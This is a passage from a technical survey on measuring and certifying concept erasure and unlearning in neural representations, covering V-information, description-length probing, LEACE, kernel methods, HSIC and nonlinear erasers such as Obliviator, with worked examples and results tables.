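A successful probe therefore proves that V can extract at least this much. Certifying absence requires the opposite bound, I_V(X→Y) ≤ ε, which means showing that no predictor in V has a loss below H_V(Y|∅) − ε. A probe that does no better than chance gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for every representation.

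If the auditor also trains the baseline predictor, the estimate may not be a lower bound, because imperfect training makes the baseline loss too high and inflates the estimate. For a labelled concept, the auditor can avoid this by using the entropy of the labels as the baseline loss.

Audits of unlearning algorithms produce evidence in the same direction. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses repeated runs, each of which involves randomly assigning batches of data to the forget set, training a model, applying unlearning, and asking an auditor to guess the assignments from the result. Certified unlearning with a small ε would limit how often anyone could guess correctly, so a good score gives a lower bound on ε. A poor score does not rule out that a better auditor would have succeeded.

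Goel and colleagues split the information about forget-set membership into the parts held only by the original model, only by the unlearned model, and by both. They call the shared part residual knowledge and suggest that a value near zero could serve as a robust certificate. But here too, a near-zero estimate from a limited probe doesn't show that the true value is near zero. Even if it were, the unlearned model could hold membership information that the original doesn't, for example if unlearning gave the forgotten texts unusual activations that a probe could recognise. An upper bound on what the unlearned model holds would have to cover both this information and the shared part.

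For some families the auditor can find the optimum and prove it. The loss of a logistic regression is a convex function of its weights w, so it lies nowhere below its tangent planes:

> loss(w′) ≥ loss(w) − ‖∇loss(w)‖ · ‖w′ − w‖

Suppose training stops where the gradient has length 0.0001, and every probe in the family has weights within 10 units of the trained probe's. Then no probe in the family can beat the trained one by more than 0.001 bits on the auditor's sample. A certificate needs this kind of upper bound.

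Extending it from the sample to the whole distribution requires a further theorem. Let Î_V be the V-information in a sample of n examples. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

> |I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_n + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the family's losses can match random noise on n examples. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution, that every log-probability lies between −B and B, and that Î_V uses the exact minimum of the loss on the sample. The bound on log-probabilities rules out predictors that give a true answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

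The margin is wide. If no predictor assigns any answer a probability below 1%, B is 6.6 bits. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is then 0.36 bits with 10,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.01 bits takes about 13 million. The true error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Mutual information is even harder to estimate in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues show that estimates from one popular method can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, however large the true mutual information is.

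The convexity argument fails for neural networks because their loss can have many local minima. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find the best network in V, while Frey and Ethayarajh assume that it does. Zhang and colleagues still describe their estimates as "boundedly close" to the true value and cite the theorem of Xu and colleagues, although the theorem covers the exact minimum, not the result of training. An upper bound for networks has to come from another argument, such as a proof that X and Y are independent, which would cover every V.

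### Counting labels, program length and time

V-information ignores how many labelled examples it takes to find a predictor. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed description-length probing, which also measures the effort of learning. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the underlying method, prequential coding, as a transmission between two people. Alice and Bob both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, which she sends in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, using −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. The total number of bits is the prequential code length. Subtracting the bits needed to send all the labels with the final probe gives the *regret*, which is roughly the number of bits Alice used to teach Bob the probe.

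Suppose there are 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, which take 1,000 bits to encode without a probe. If a probe on one layer predicts perfectly after 20 labels, the total code length is about 20 bits. If a probe on another layer needs 900 labels, it is about 900 bits. Given enough data, V-information is one bit per label for both layers, but an extractor with only 100 labels can use only the first. A long code can therefore support a claim that the knowledge is absent for people with little labelled data. The claim doesn't cover someone who already knows how the layer stores the concept, perhaps from studying the original model, and so needs no labels. A long code from one probe also doesn't prove that the knowledge is hard to extract, since a different probe might learn faster and give a shorter code.

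Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that V-entropy limits how long a predictor may run but not how long it takes to find. Their alternative considers all programs P that can evaluate and sample their predictions within T steps, and selects the one that minimises

> |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

For a program that predicts the data X within a time limit T, the total description length is the program's length in bits plus the expected number of bits needed to encode X using its predictions. For the program that minimizes this total, the second term is the *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X), which measures the part of the data that still looks random to an observer with this much time. The program's length is the *epiplexity* S_T(X), which measures the structure that such an observer can learn. A program can include trained weights, which make it longer, or do the training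 itself, which uses some of the allowed time.

A good pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits, and its output has a Shannon entropy of k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly n and its epiplexity is nearly constant, so the output counts as noise with almost nothing to learn.

The definition still doesn't fully count the difficulty of finding the program. Suppose a developer encrypts a long document under one fixed 256-bit key. The best program contains the key, which adds 256 bits to its length, and decrypts the document quickly, although nobody could find that program. V-information has the same gap if V includes a predictor with the key built in. The remedy, as with the program that always prints "1948", is to fix the extractor before drawing the secret, here the key, at random.

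### From activations to weights

Almost all of these measurements take X to be a model's activations, which vary from text to text, but the definition of V-information also allows X to be the weights themselves. Deeb and Roger's condition for the removal of a fact, I(U(θ);Y) = 0, then becomes I_V(U(θ)→Y) ≤ ε, where each member of V is a procedure that guesses Y from a set of weights. The procedure might query the model, probe it, or fine-tune it within a fixed limit on training. Like mutual information, V-information needs a distribution over weights, so the auditor has to train models with different values of Y.

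*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* gives an example of such an experiment, in which the secret is the random choice of which batches the algorithm must forget. Each run hides many of these choices at once, which yields more evidence per trained model. To test knowledge instead, an auditor could plant invented facts with random answers, but the results would apply to real facts only if training stores both kinds in the same way and unlearning removes them in the same way.

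Finzi and colleagues offer a method that needs only one set of weights. They define time-bounded entropy and epiplexity given a fixed string, which can be a model m. Let Y be the answers to a list of hazardous questions. The knowledge that m supplies is then how much S_T + H_T, the total number of bits needed to encode Y, falls when the program can consult m. This is a time-limited version of the Kolmogorov measure that Morris and colleagues use for memorisation. Finzi and colleagues suggest using it to work out which further data would help a model most, rather than for unlearning.

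An auditor who tried to use it would again be unable to get the bound they need. Any actual code for Y gives only an upper bound on the number of bits Y requires, with or without m, and subtracting one upper bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. Finzi and colleagues run into this problem with their simpler estimate of how much information a network's weights contain, which is the area under the training loss curve above the final loss. They describe this estimate as not rigorous.

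Their more careful estimate does give an upper bound. In *requential coding*, a student model trains on synthetic text that a teacher model generates. Each step adds a number of bits roughly equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how far they differ. The total is the expected length of a code from which someone else could rebuild the student exactly, given the same architecture, starting weights and source of randomness. On average, the student's weights can hold no more information about the teacher's training data than this. The estimate is usually several times smaller than the simpler one and takes two to ten times as long to compute.

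Like the cap set by the size of the weights, this bound limits only the amount of information, not its content. A million bits is more than enough for a short protocol. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. The board-first format had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the two models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first model was clearly better at evaluating positions.

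A model can also be capable while storing little structure. In another experiment, transformers had to predict a later state of a row of cells that a simple rule updates repeatedly. As computation increased, the best models that predicted the final state directly contained more structure. Beyond a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate states did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned the simple rule and was running it step by step.

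## Linear guardedness: hiding a concept from every linear classifier

An auditor can show that a representation contains no information about a labelled concept that a linear predictor could use just by checking that the average representation is the same in every class. For most other families of predictors, there is no practical way to show this.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, call an edited representation *ε-guarded* against a concept Y if its V-information about Y is below ε. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, extend the idea from log loss to other losses. In effect, a representation X guards Y against a family V if, for every loss L in a chosen class, no predictor in V beats the best constant:

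> inf over f in V of E[L(f(X), Y)] = inf over constants c of E[L(c, Y)]

*Linear guardedness* takes V to be all functions f(x) = Ax + b, which output one score per class, and requires the equation to hold for every non-negative loss that is convex in the scores. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of its values at each. Log loss, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. The error rate is not, so some linear rules can still predict the concept with fewer errors than the best constant guess.

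### Why equal averages are enough

Let μ be the overall mean of X and μ_y its mean over the inputs in class y, and suppose that every μ_y equals μ. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Applied within each class, it gives, for any linear predictor:

> E[L(AX + b, Y)] = Σ P(y) E[L(AX + b, y) | Y = y]
>
> ≥ Σ P(y) L(Aμ_y + b, y)
>
> = Σ P(y) L(Aμ + b, y)

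The last line is the loss of a constant predictor that outputs Aμ + b for every input. So no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor.

The converse can be proved with log loss alone. The best constant prediction gives each class i its true frequency P(i). Starting from that prediction, with zero weights on the input, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights for class i is P(i)(μ − μ_i). If μ_i differs from μ, the slope is nonzero, so a small step in the opposite direction gives a linear predictor with lower loss than the best constant. Guardedness therefore requires the means to be equal.

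The class means are equal exactly when the representation has zero covariance with the class labels, because the covariance of activation j with the indicator of class i is P(i) times the j-th entry of μ_i − μ. With 768 activations and two classes, an auditor has 768 differences to check, and if they are all zero, the auditor doesn't need to search for a better linear probe. For a numerical concept, such as a person's age, zero covariance guarantees only that no linear predictor reduces the squared error.

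The proof also yields an approximate guarantee. The loss of a logistic regression changes by at most 1.44 bits for each unit of change in its score. If the regression's weight vector has length at most B, its loss is at most 1.44·B·D bits lower than that of the best constant prediction, where D is the average distance from the class means to the overall mean, weighted by class frequency. With B = 10 and D = 0.005, the limit is 0.07 bits.

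### The LEACE eraser

If the averages differ, the developer has to edit the representation. An edit of the form r(x) = Px + c multiplies the covariance between representation and concept by P, so guardedness requires P to map every column of that covariance matrix to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which also erases all other information. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit of this form that achieves guardedness with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖².

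With two classes, the derivation takes a few steps. Let d = μ₁ − μ₀, let Σ be the covariance matrix of X (assumed invertible), and let s be the linear score that best predicts the class in the least-squares sense. Up to scale, s(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). The part of the class label that s fails to predict is uncorrelated with every activation. A linear function of X is therefore uncorrelated with the class exactly when it is uncorrelated with s. The closest such function to any one activation is the residual from regressing that activation on s, and taking this residual for each activation gives

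> r(x) = x − d · dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Because each activation gets its own best approximation, the same edit is optimal however one weights errors in different directions. For more than two classes, Belrose and colleagues' general formula rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling.

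For example, suppose two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Then d points along the first axis and s is proportional to 2x₁ − x₂. The formula subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first coordinate and leaves the second alone:

> r(x) = (x₂/2, x₂)

Both class means are now (0, 0). The mean squared change is E[(x₁ − x₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + ½ = 1.5. Earlier methods used an orthogonal projection, which would set the first coordinate to zero, for a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 2. LEACE changes the data less because x₂ is correlated with x₁, so x₂/2 is a closer substitute for x₁ than zero.

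The smaller change helps the network's later layers, which learned to work with the original activations. It makes no difference to an extractor who trains a new probe without a limit on its weights, because both outputs are invertible functions of x₂.

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on short biographies that BERT had turned into vectors. After they applied it, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In a separate test on 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it uses, had removed 360 after 20 rounds and still left some of the concept detectable.

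Such small edits made it possible to erase a concept at every layer, a procedure called *concept scrubbing*. Because an edit at one layer changes what later layers receive, the procedure fits and applies an eraser at each layer before running the edited activations through the next. When the researchers scrubbed parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They concluded that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information.

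In the largest Pythia model tested, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their frequencies alone. The model had lost more than its knowledge of parts of speech, so the increase overstates how much the model relied on them.

### Four clusters that a line cannot separate

A linearly guarded concept can still be recovered by a nonlinear function, as the two coin flips discussed earlier show. The four outcomes (±1, ±1) are equally common. Matching flips lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both class means are (0, 0). The data are therefore linearly guarded and LEACE leaves them unchanged, but whether the flips match can still be computed from the product x₁x₂.

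A network can recover the label without multiplying the two numbers. A ReLU unit, common in neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If one unit is applied to x₁ + x₂ and another to −x₁ − x₂, their outputs sum to |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 when the flips match and 0 when they don't. One ordinary layer can therefore make the concept linearly readable again, which is why concept scrubbing has to erase it again at each layer.

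A linear rule can still do better than chance on these points. If it draws a line that cuts off the corner at (1, −1) and calls everything on the other side a match, it gets three of the four clusters right. This is consistent with the theorem because the error rate isn't a convex loss.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose that in one class an activation equals 9 10% of the time and −1 otherwise, while in the other class it equals −9 and 1 with the same frequencies. Both averages are zero, but the sign of the activation identifies the class 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) also notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking, which is what AUC measures, when the class means are equal. The claim that LEACE stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept therefore holds if detection is measured by average convex loss, but not if it means classifying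 correctly more often than a guess would.

### Predictions made from a guarded representation

If a developer removes gender from a set of biographies and then trains a classifier on the result to predict profession, the predictions may still reveal gender. Ravfogel and colleagues study this for log-linear models, which compute a linear score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with softmax. With two classes, such a model is logistic regression.

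When the predictions take only two values, such as nurse or physician, the researchers prove a limit on the leak for *discretised* models, which give one fixed probability on one side of a flat boundary and the complementary probability on the other. If no discretised model can extract ε bits about gender from the representation, none can extract ε bits from the prediction. The prediction depends only on which side of a flat boundary the representation falls, so any discretised model that guesses gender from the prediction is also a discretised model of the representation.

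They also prove a version for accuracy. Suppose men and women are equally common, and no linear rule can guess gender from the representation with accuracy above ½ + ε. Then the shares of men and women whom the classifier labels as nurses differ by at most 2ε. If the shares differed by more, guessing gender from the predicted profession would be more accurate than the assumption allows.

Equal class means do not guarantee that the premise of either theorem holds. In the four-cluster data, a classifier that outputs "yes" only in the corner at (1, −1) reveals 0.31 bits about the label, although a logistic regression on the points themselves can extract nothing. A developer who used LEACE would have to show separately that discretised models or linear rules fail.

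With more than two classes, the softmax can undo the erasure completely. Take four classes whose weight vectors are α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1), their scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the model predicts the first class, with 99.5% probability when α = 3. Similarly, it predicts a different class at each of the other three corners. The predicted class therefore identifies the cluster, and a second log-linear model can learn to map two of the classes to "match" and the other two to "no match".

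Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any data that flat boundaries through the origin divide into regions with only one value of the concept each. A softmax with one class per region recovers a balanced two-valued concept almost entirely. A language model's output layer may therefore be able to recover an erased concept, because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step even though the scores themselves are linear. Earlier work had assumed that the layer's linearity prevented this.

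The researchers tested this on BERT's vectors for biographies, using an adversarially trained projection to remove gender. Afterwards, linear models predicted gender at most two percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. Ordinary classifiers for 15 pairs of professions leaked little information about gender.

They then trained two log-linear models together. The first assigned each input one of a small number of labels, and the second guessed gender from that label. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. These labels had nothing to do with professions, so the result shows what an attacker can build, and an ordinary classifier with many professions may leak much less. Together, the two models are in effect a small neural network, although each belongs to the family that the projection was supposed to guard against.

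### Guarded on the sample, exposed on new inputs

The proofs assume that the developer knows the true means and covariances, but in practice the developer estimates them from a sample. LEACE makes the means exactly equal on that sample, so a logistic regression trained to its optimum on the same data gives every input the same score and has an AUC of exactly 0.5. He and colleagues point out that such a probe tests nothing, because LEACE guarantees this result by construction.

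On new data, the class means still differ because the eraser removes an estimate of the direction between them, and that estimate is slightly off. Let n be the sample size, m the number of activations and p the share of inputs with the concept. He and colleagues estimate that, once the data are rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, the squared distance left between the class means is about (m − 1)/(n·p(1 − p)), provided the concept was strong before erasure.

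Assuming each class follows a normal distribution, they convert this into a rough upper limit on a linear attacker's AUC. With 768 activations and 10,000 balanced examples, the limit is 0.65. With a million examples, it falls to 0.52. If only 1% of the 10,000 examples have the concept, the limit is about 0.98. An actual attacker would usually do worse because it also has to learn the remaining direction from data. In tests on face photographs, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

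More data won't help if the inputs change. If (1, 1) comes to make up 90% of the matching points in the four-cluster data, the mean of that class moves to (0.8, 0.8) while the mean of the other stays at (0, 0), and a linear probe starts to work. An extractor who can choose the inputs can cause this deliberately, for example by using only inputs with x₁ = 1, for which the label is the sign of x₂. A developer who fits an eraser on English encyclopedia articles has no guarantee for chat messages in Korean, or even for the subset of those articles about one country.

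### Leakage among inputs that share a task label

He and colleagues examine a medical case of this kind. A hospital shares numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal earlier treatment. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the presence of a tube with an AUC of 0.886. The hospital accepts that inference but doesn't want the representations to reveal anything more about the tube.

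A linear eraser can't fully meet this aim and also equalise the overall means. To reveal nothing further to linear predictors, the average representation within each diagnosis must be the same with and without a tube. Call it g₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and g₀ for the rest. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and π₀ the same share among patients without a tube. The overall means for patients with and without a tube then differ by

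> (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

Since π₁ and π₀ differ, linear guardedness over the whole population requires g₁ = g₀, and then no linear predictor can detect a collapsed lung either. To keep the representation useful to linear predictors, the hospital must choose between hiding the tube across the whole population and hiding it among patients with the same diagnosis. He et al. introduce a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the means within each diagnosis. The table shows the AUC on new patients for both erasers, applied to representations from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays.

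| What someone tries to predict | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with linear attackers only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, with a small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

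After LEACE, an attacker still scores 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, where guessing gives 0.5. An auditor who tested all patients together and used the diagnosis as the baseline would miss this leak, because the attack then scores below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives. LEACE also makes linear classifiers much worse at detecting the disease. TC-LEACE avoids most of that decline but does not reduce the leak.

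He and colleagues separated the two causes of the linear leak by fitting the erasers on the same representations that the hospital would release, which removes sampling error. LEACE still left a linear AUC of 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one, as the formula predicts. TC-LEACE left 0.502 and 0.483, so most of its linear leak on new patients was sampling error. This is unsurprising, since the whole dataset contains only 170 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. Neural networks still reached an AUC of 0.655 within diagnoses, because no linear guarantee limits them.

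The same study tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, attackers' average AUC within task groups was between 0.860 and 0.900, and they kept more than 90% of their original advantage over guessing. Most of these pairs were only weakly associated and linear attackers did much worse, so the leak came mainly from nonlinear attacks rather than from the conflict between the two goals. TC-LEACE helped only with strongly associated pairs, and its planned test over all pairs failed.

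Belrose and colleagues found a related effect in biographies. Among people in the same profession, they measured how much more often a classifier recognised that profession for one gender than for the other. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors.

An eraser that uses the true label of each record can even add information. He and colleagues tested a method that estimates how much the attribute shifts the average representation and subtracts that shift from each record with the attribute. Belrose and colleagues derive essentially the same calculation as "Oracle LEACE", the smallest edit for someone who knows every label. On the X-rays, the method made tubes easier to detect within a diagnosis than before erasure, raising the AUC of neural networks by 0.066 to 0.142 across three image models.

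For example, suppose an activation is 1 in 75% of records with the attribute and in 25% of records without it, and 0 otherwise. The averages differ by 0.5, so the method subtracts 0.5 from each record with the attribute. Both averages are now 0.25, but records with the attribute have a value of −0.5 or 0.5, while the others have 0 or 1. Anyone who sees the value can tell with certainty whether the record has the attribute. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the edited value depends on the attribute as well as on the original activation.

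### What the proof certifies

When a developer fits LEACE at one layer, the proof supports this sentence:

> On the sample used to fit the eraser, with the eraser applied at this layer of this version of the model, no affine predictor of this label from the activations has a lower average convex loss than the best constant prediction.

To extend the claim to new inputs, the developer needs a bound on how far apart the class means can be on those inputs and a limit on the size of the predictor's weights. The claim also applies only with the eraser in place. LEACE edits activations while the model runs and leaves the original weights unchanged, so someone who has the weights can run the model without it.

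Hiding a label at one layer doesn't stop a model from answering questions on the subject. Scrubbing parts of speech from every layer made the models worse at predicting text, but the researchers had to measure that effect because no theorem connects a guarded label to the loss of a capability.

The definition holds trivially for a single fact, as zero mutual information did for the value of 2^100. The founding year of the World Health Organization doesn't vary from text to text, so no predictor can improve on the constant answer 1948, and every model's activations guard the year.

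If the auditor instead treats the weights as the representation and varies the year between training runs, linear guardedness requires the 1948 models and the 1949 models to have the same average weights. Even if the averages matched, an extractor could still get the year by asking any one model, because a network's answer is a nonlinear function of its weights.

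## Guarding against nonlinear predictors

Linear guardedness does not protect against an extractor that multiplies two activations or passes them through another network layer. A developer can widen the family V to cover such extractors.

Guarding against a wider family of predictors requires the eraser to remove more of the representation. If no predictor at all is to succeed, it must remove at least H(Y) bits. The auditor also can no longer prove erasure simply by comparing class means, because that proof covers only linear predictors.

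### Erasing a concept in a kernel's feature space

Kernel methods turn nonlinear prediction into linear prediction from a longer list of features. A *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the inner product of two feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x′) without computing the vectors themselves. For the kernel (1 + x·x′)², the features are, up to scaling, a constant, the activations in x, their squares and their pairwise products. A linear predictor on these features is a quadratic predictor on x, so a developer can guard against quadratic predictors by applying a linear eraser to φ(x).

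In the earlier example of four clusters at (±1, ±1), the label is the sign of x₁x₂. The class means of the features differ only in the product x₁x₂, so the eraser sets that feature to zero and leaves the others unchanged. But x₁ and x₂ are still among the features, and multiplying them recovers the label, so the eraser guards only against predictors that are linear in these features.

Quadratic features can also miss the concept entirely. The activation in the earlier example is 9 or −1 in one class and −9 or 1 in the other. Its mean is 0 and its mean square is 9 in both classes, so a quadratic eraser has nothing to remove. Its mean cube is 72 in the first class and −72 in the second, and a cubic predictor can use that difference.

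In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested a kernel version of a linear eraser on real data. It hid gender from certain nonlinear predictors, but they found no single kernel space that held all the information about gender, and concluded that it is hard to protect against all nonlinear predictors at once. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, add that linear erasure in a feature space would guarantee independence only if the features were roughly normally distributed.

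### A measure that detects any dependence

Instead of editing feature vectors, a developer can edit the representation itself and require it to be independent of the concept. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) measures how far it is from that. Let k be a kernel on representations and l a kernel on labels, and let (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) be independent copies of the pair (X, Y). Then

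> HSIC(X, Y) = E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y″)]

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) equals the sum of the squared covariances between the kernel features of X and those of Y. With linear kernels, these are the ordinary covariances that LEACE sets to zero. The usual estimate from n examples is trace(KHLH)/n², where K contains the kernel values for all pairs of X samples, L contains those for Y, and H subtracts averages.

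A kernel is *characteristic* if any two distributions with the same average feature vector are identical. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), has this property. For a two-valued label, HSIC is proportional to the squared distance between the two classes' average feature vectors. If HSIC is zero with a characteristic kernel, both classes have the same distribution and no predictor can tell them apart. This result doesn't apply to kernelized erasure, which equalises the averages of the edited feature vectors rather than those of φ applied to the released representation.

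The four clusters show the difference between kernels. Code the label Y as +1 or −1 and let l(y, y′) = yy′. Since the average label is zero, the last two terms of the formula vanish. The first term adds the kernel values of pairs with the same label and subtracts those of pairs with different labels, each weighted by its share. With σ² = 2, the values are:

| Pair of points | Share of pairs | Labels | Linear kernel x·x′ | Gaussian kernel |
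|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same point twice | ¼ | Same | 2 | 1 |
| Opposite corners | ¼ | Same | −2 | 0.135 |
| Neighbouring corners | ½ | Different | 0 | 0.368 |

The linear kernel gives ¼·2 − ¼·2 − ½·0 = 0, so covariance misses the dependence. The Gaussian kernel gives ¼·1 + ¼·0.135 − ½·0.368 = 0.10.

A small positive HSIC proves much less than an HSIC of zero. If the developer divides all activations by 10 and keeps σ the same, HSIC falls from 0.10 to 0.000025, although the sign of the product still gives the label. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses this kind of rescaling to prove that HSIC doesn't determine mutual information. Developers therefore fix the length of the vectors before measuring HSIC.

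Rare leaks are harder to detect. If 1% of inputs reveal the label and the rest carry no information about it, the distance between the class averages is 1% of what it would be for the leaking inputs alone. HSIC squares that distance, so its value is at most 0.00005 with these kernels. Even when inputs and labels are independent, the usual estimate of HSIC from 5,000 examples can average as much as 0.0002, so a leak of this size is easy to miss.

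### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, lowers HSIC over several rounds. In each round, a small neural network called the encoder turns its input Xᵢ into an output Z. Let S be the unwanted concept, Y the label of a task that should still work, and X the original representation. Training minimises

> HSIC(Z, S) − τ_y HSIC(Z, Y) − τ_x HSIC(Z, X) − τ_i HSIC(Z, Xᵢ)

where the τ's are weights that the developer chooses. Without task labels, the method drops the term for Y. The terms for X and Xᵢ are useful even when Y is available. HSIC adds many separate dependencies into one number, so training tends to sacrifice the weak ones, and information that is only weakly related to Y may be more prominent in X.

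The second stage keeps the encoder fixed and searches a kernel's feature space for functions of Z that covary strongly with X, Xᵢ and Y but have zero covariance with S on the sample. This is an eigenvalue problem with a direct solution. The values of the chosen functions become the input for the next round. On its own, this stage would have the same weakness as kernelized erasure, but the next encoder works on whatever dependence remains. A single encoder without these rounds stalled before fully hiding the concept.

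The researchers tested the method on gender in short biographies and on race in two sets of tweets, with dialect as a proxy for race. They used vectors from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model and a small Llama model. They then tried to recover the concept with ten attackers: three training runs of a neural network with two hidden layers, and seven versions of a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. They reported the highest accuracy among the ten as the leak.

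On a separate set of vectors from DeepMoji, a model trained on tweets, they varied how closely race and sentiment were related. In the 80% column, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English. The table shows the accuracy of sentiment prediction when erasure has reduced the accuracy of race prediction to a given level:

| Accuracy at predicting race | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
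|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Hiding race lowers sentiment accuracy by less than one point when race is unrelated to sentiment, and by nearly 15 points in the most skewed data. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. But some loss would be unavoidable in a population with that skew and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets. No output independent of race could match the sentiment of more than 70% of those tweets, even if the original representation identified both race and sentiment perfectly.

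The last few percentage points of accuracy are also the slowest to remove. On BERT vectors fine-tuned for the biographies, the version without task labels took 38 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 70 minutes to reduce it from 63% to chance.

### Matching distributions and reconstructing the input

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) compares the classes directly. Its method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the *maximum mean discrepancy*, the distance between the classes' average feature vectors. For two classes this is the same target as HSIC, but LEOPARD can only discard dimensions. That is enough for the four-cluster data, where keeping x₁ and discarding x₂ makes the two classes identical and preserves one of the two bits, the most that perfect erasure allows.

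Real representations may need to lose many more dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that their training left strong linear signals in place, so they usually apply a version of LEACE first. They also acknowledge that a linear projection has trouble with nonlinearly encoded concepts. After tweet vectors were reduced to 15 dimensions, a neural network could still predict race correctly 57% of the time. The figure was 54% for two older nonlinear methods, which also preserved sentiment better.

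Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder. Its encoder turns the representation X into a code Z, and its decoder reconstructs X from Z and the concept C. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a weight times HSIC(Z, C). Since the decoder receives C separately, Z doesn't need to contain it.

Their main theorem assumes that X is an invertible function of C and some other content U, that U is independent of C, and that all of these are discrete. If reconstruction is perfect and Z is exactly independent of C, then

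> I(X;Z) = H(X|C) = H(U)

and no other deterministic code that is independent of C keeps more information about X. H(X|C) is the limit on perfect erasure derived earlier, and the code reaches it because anyone who has Z and C can reconstruct X exactly.

These conditions, which the paper describes as sufficient for perfect nonlinear guardedness, already include it, since they require Z to be independent of C. The theorem adds that such a code preserves as much as possible. A second result, for imperfect reconstruction, also concerns only preservation. If the reconstruction error is small and U depends stably on X, the extractor can recover U approximately. Neither result limits what a predictor can learn about C when HSIC is small but not zero.

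The assumption about U is also strong. It requires every group to have the same probabilities after reordering, the same condition under which the erasure function described earlier reached its bound. It fails if the content worth keeping is correlated with the concept, as profession is with gender. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually made C depend on one part of U. A neural network still couldn't predict C from the code, but the code lost more and more information about that part of U.

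Researchers have tested all three methods on gender in BERT's vectors of biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time. The approximate figures for Obliviator and the autoencoder come from Simai and colleagues, who tested both with the same type of network.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80% | Neural network |
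| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Neural networks, average of five runs |
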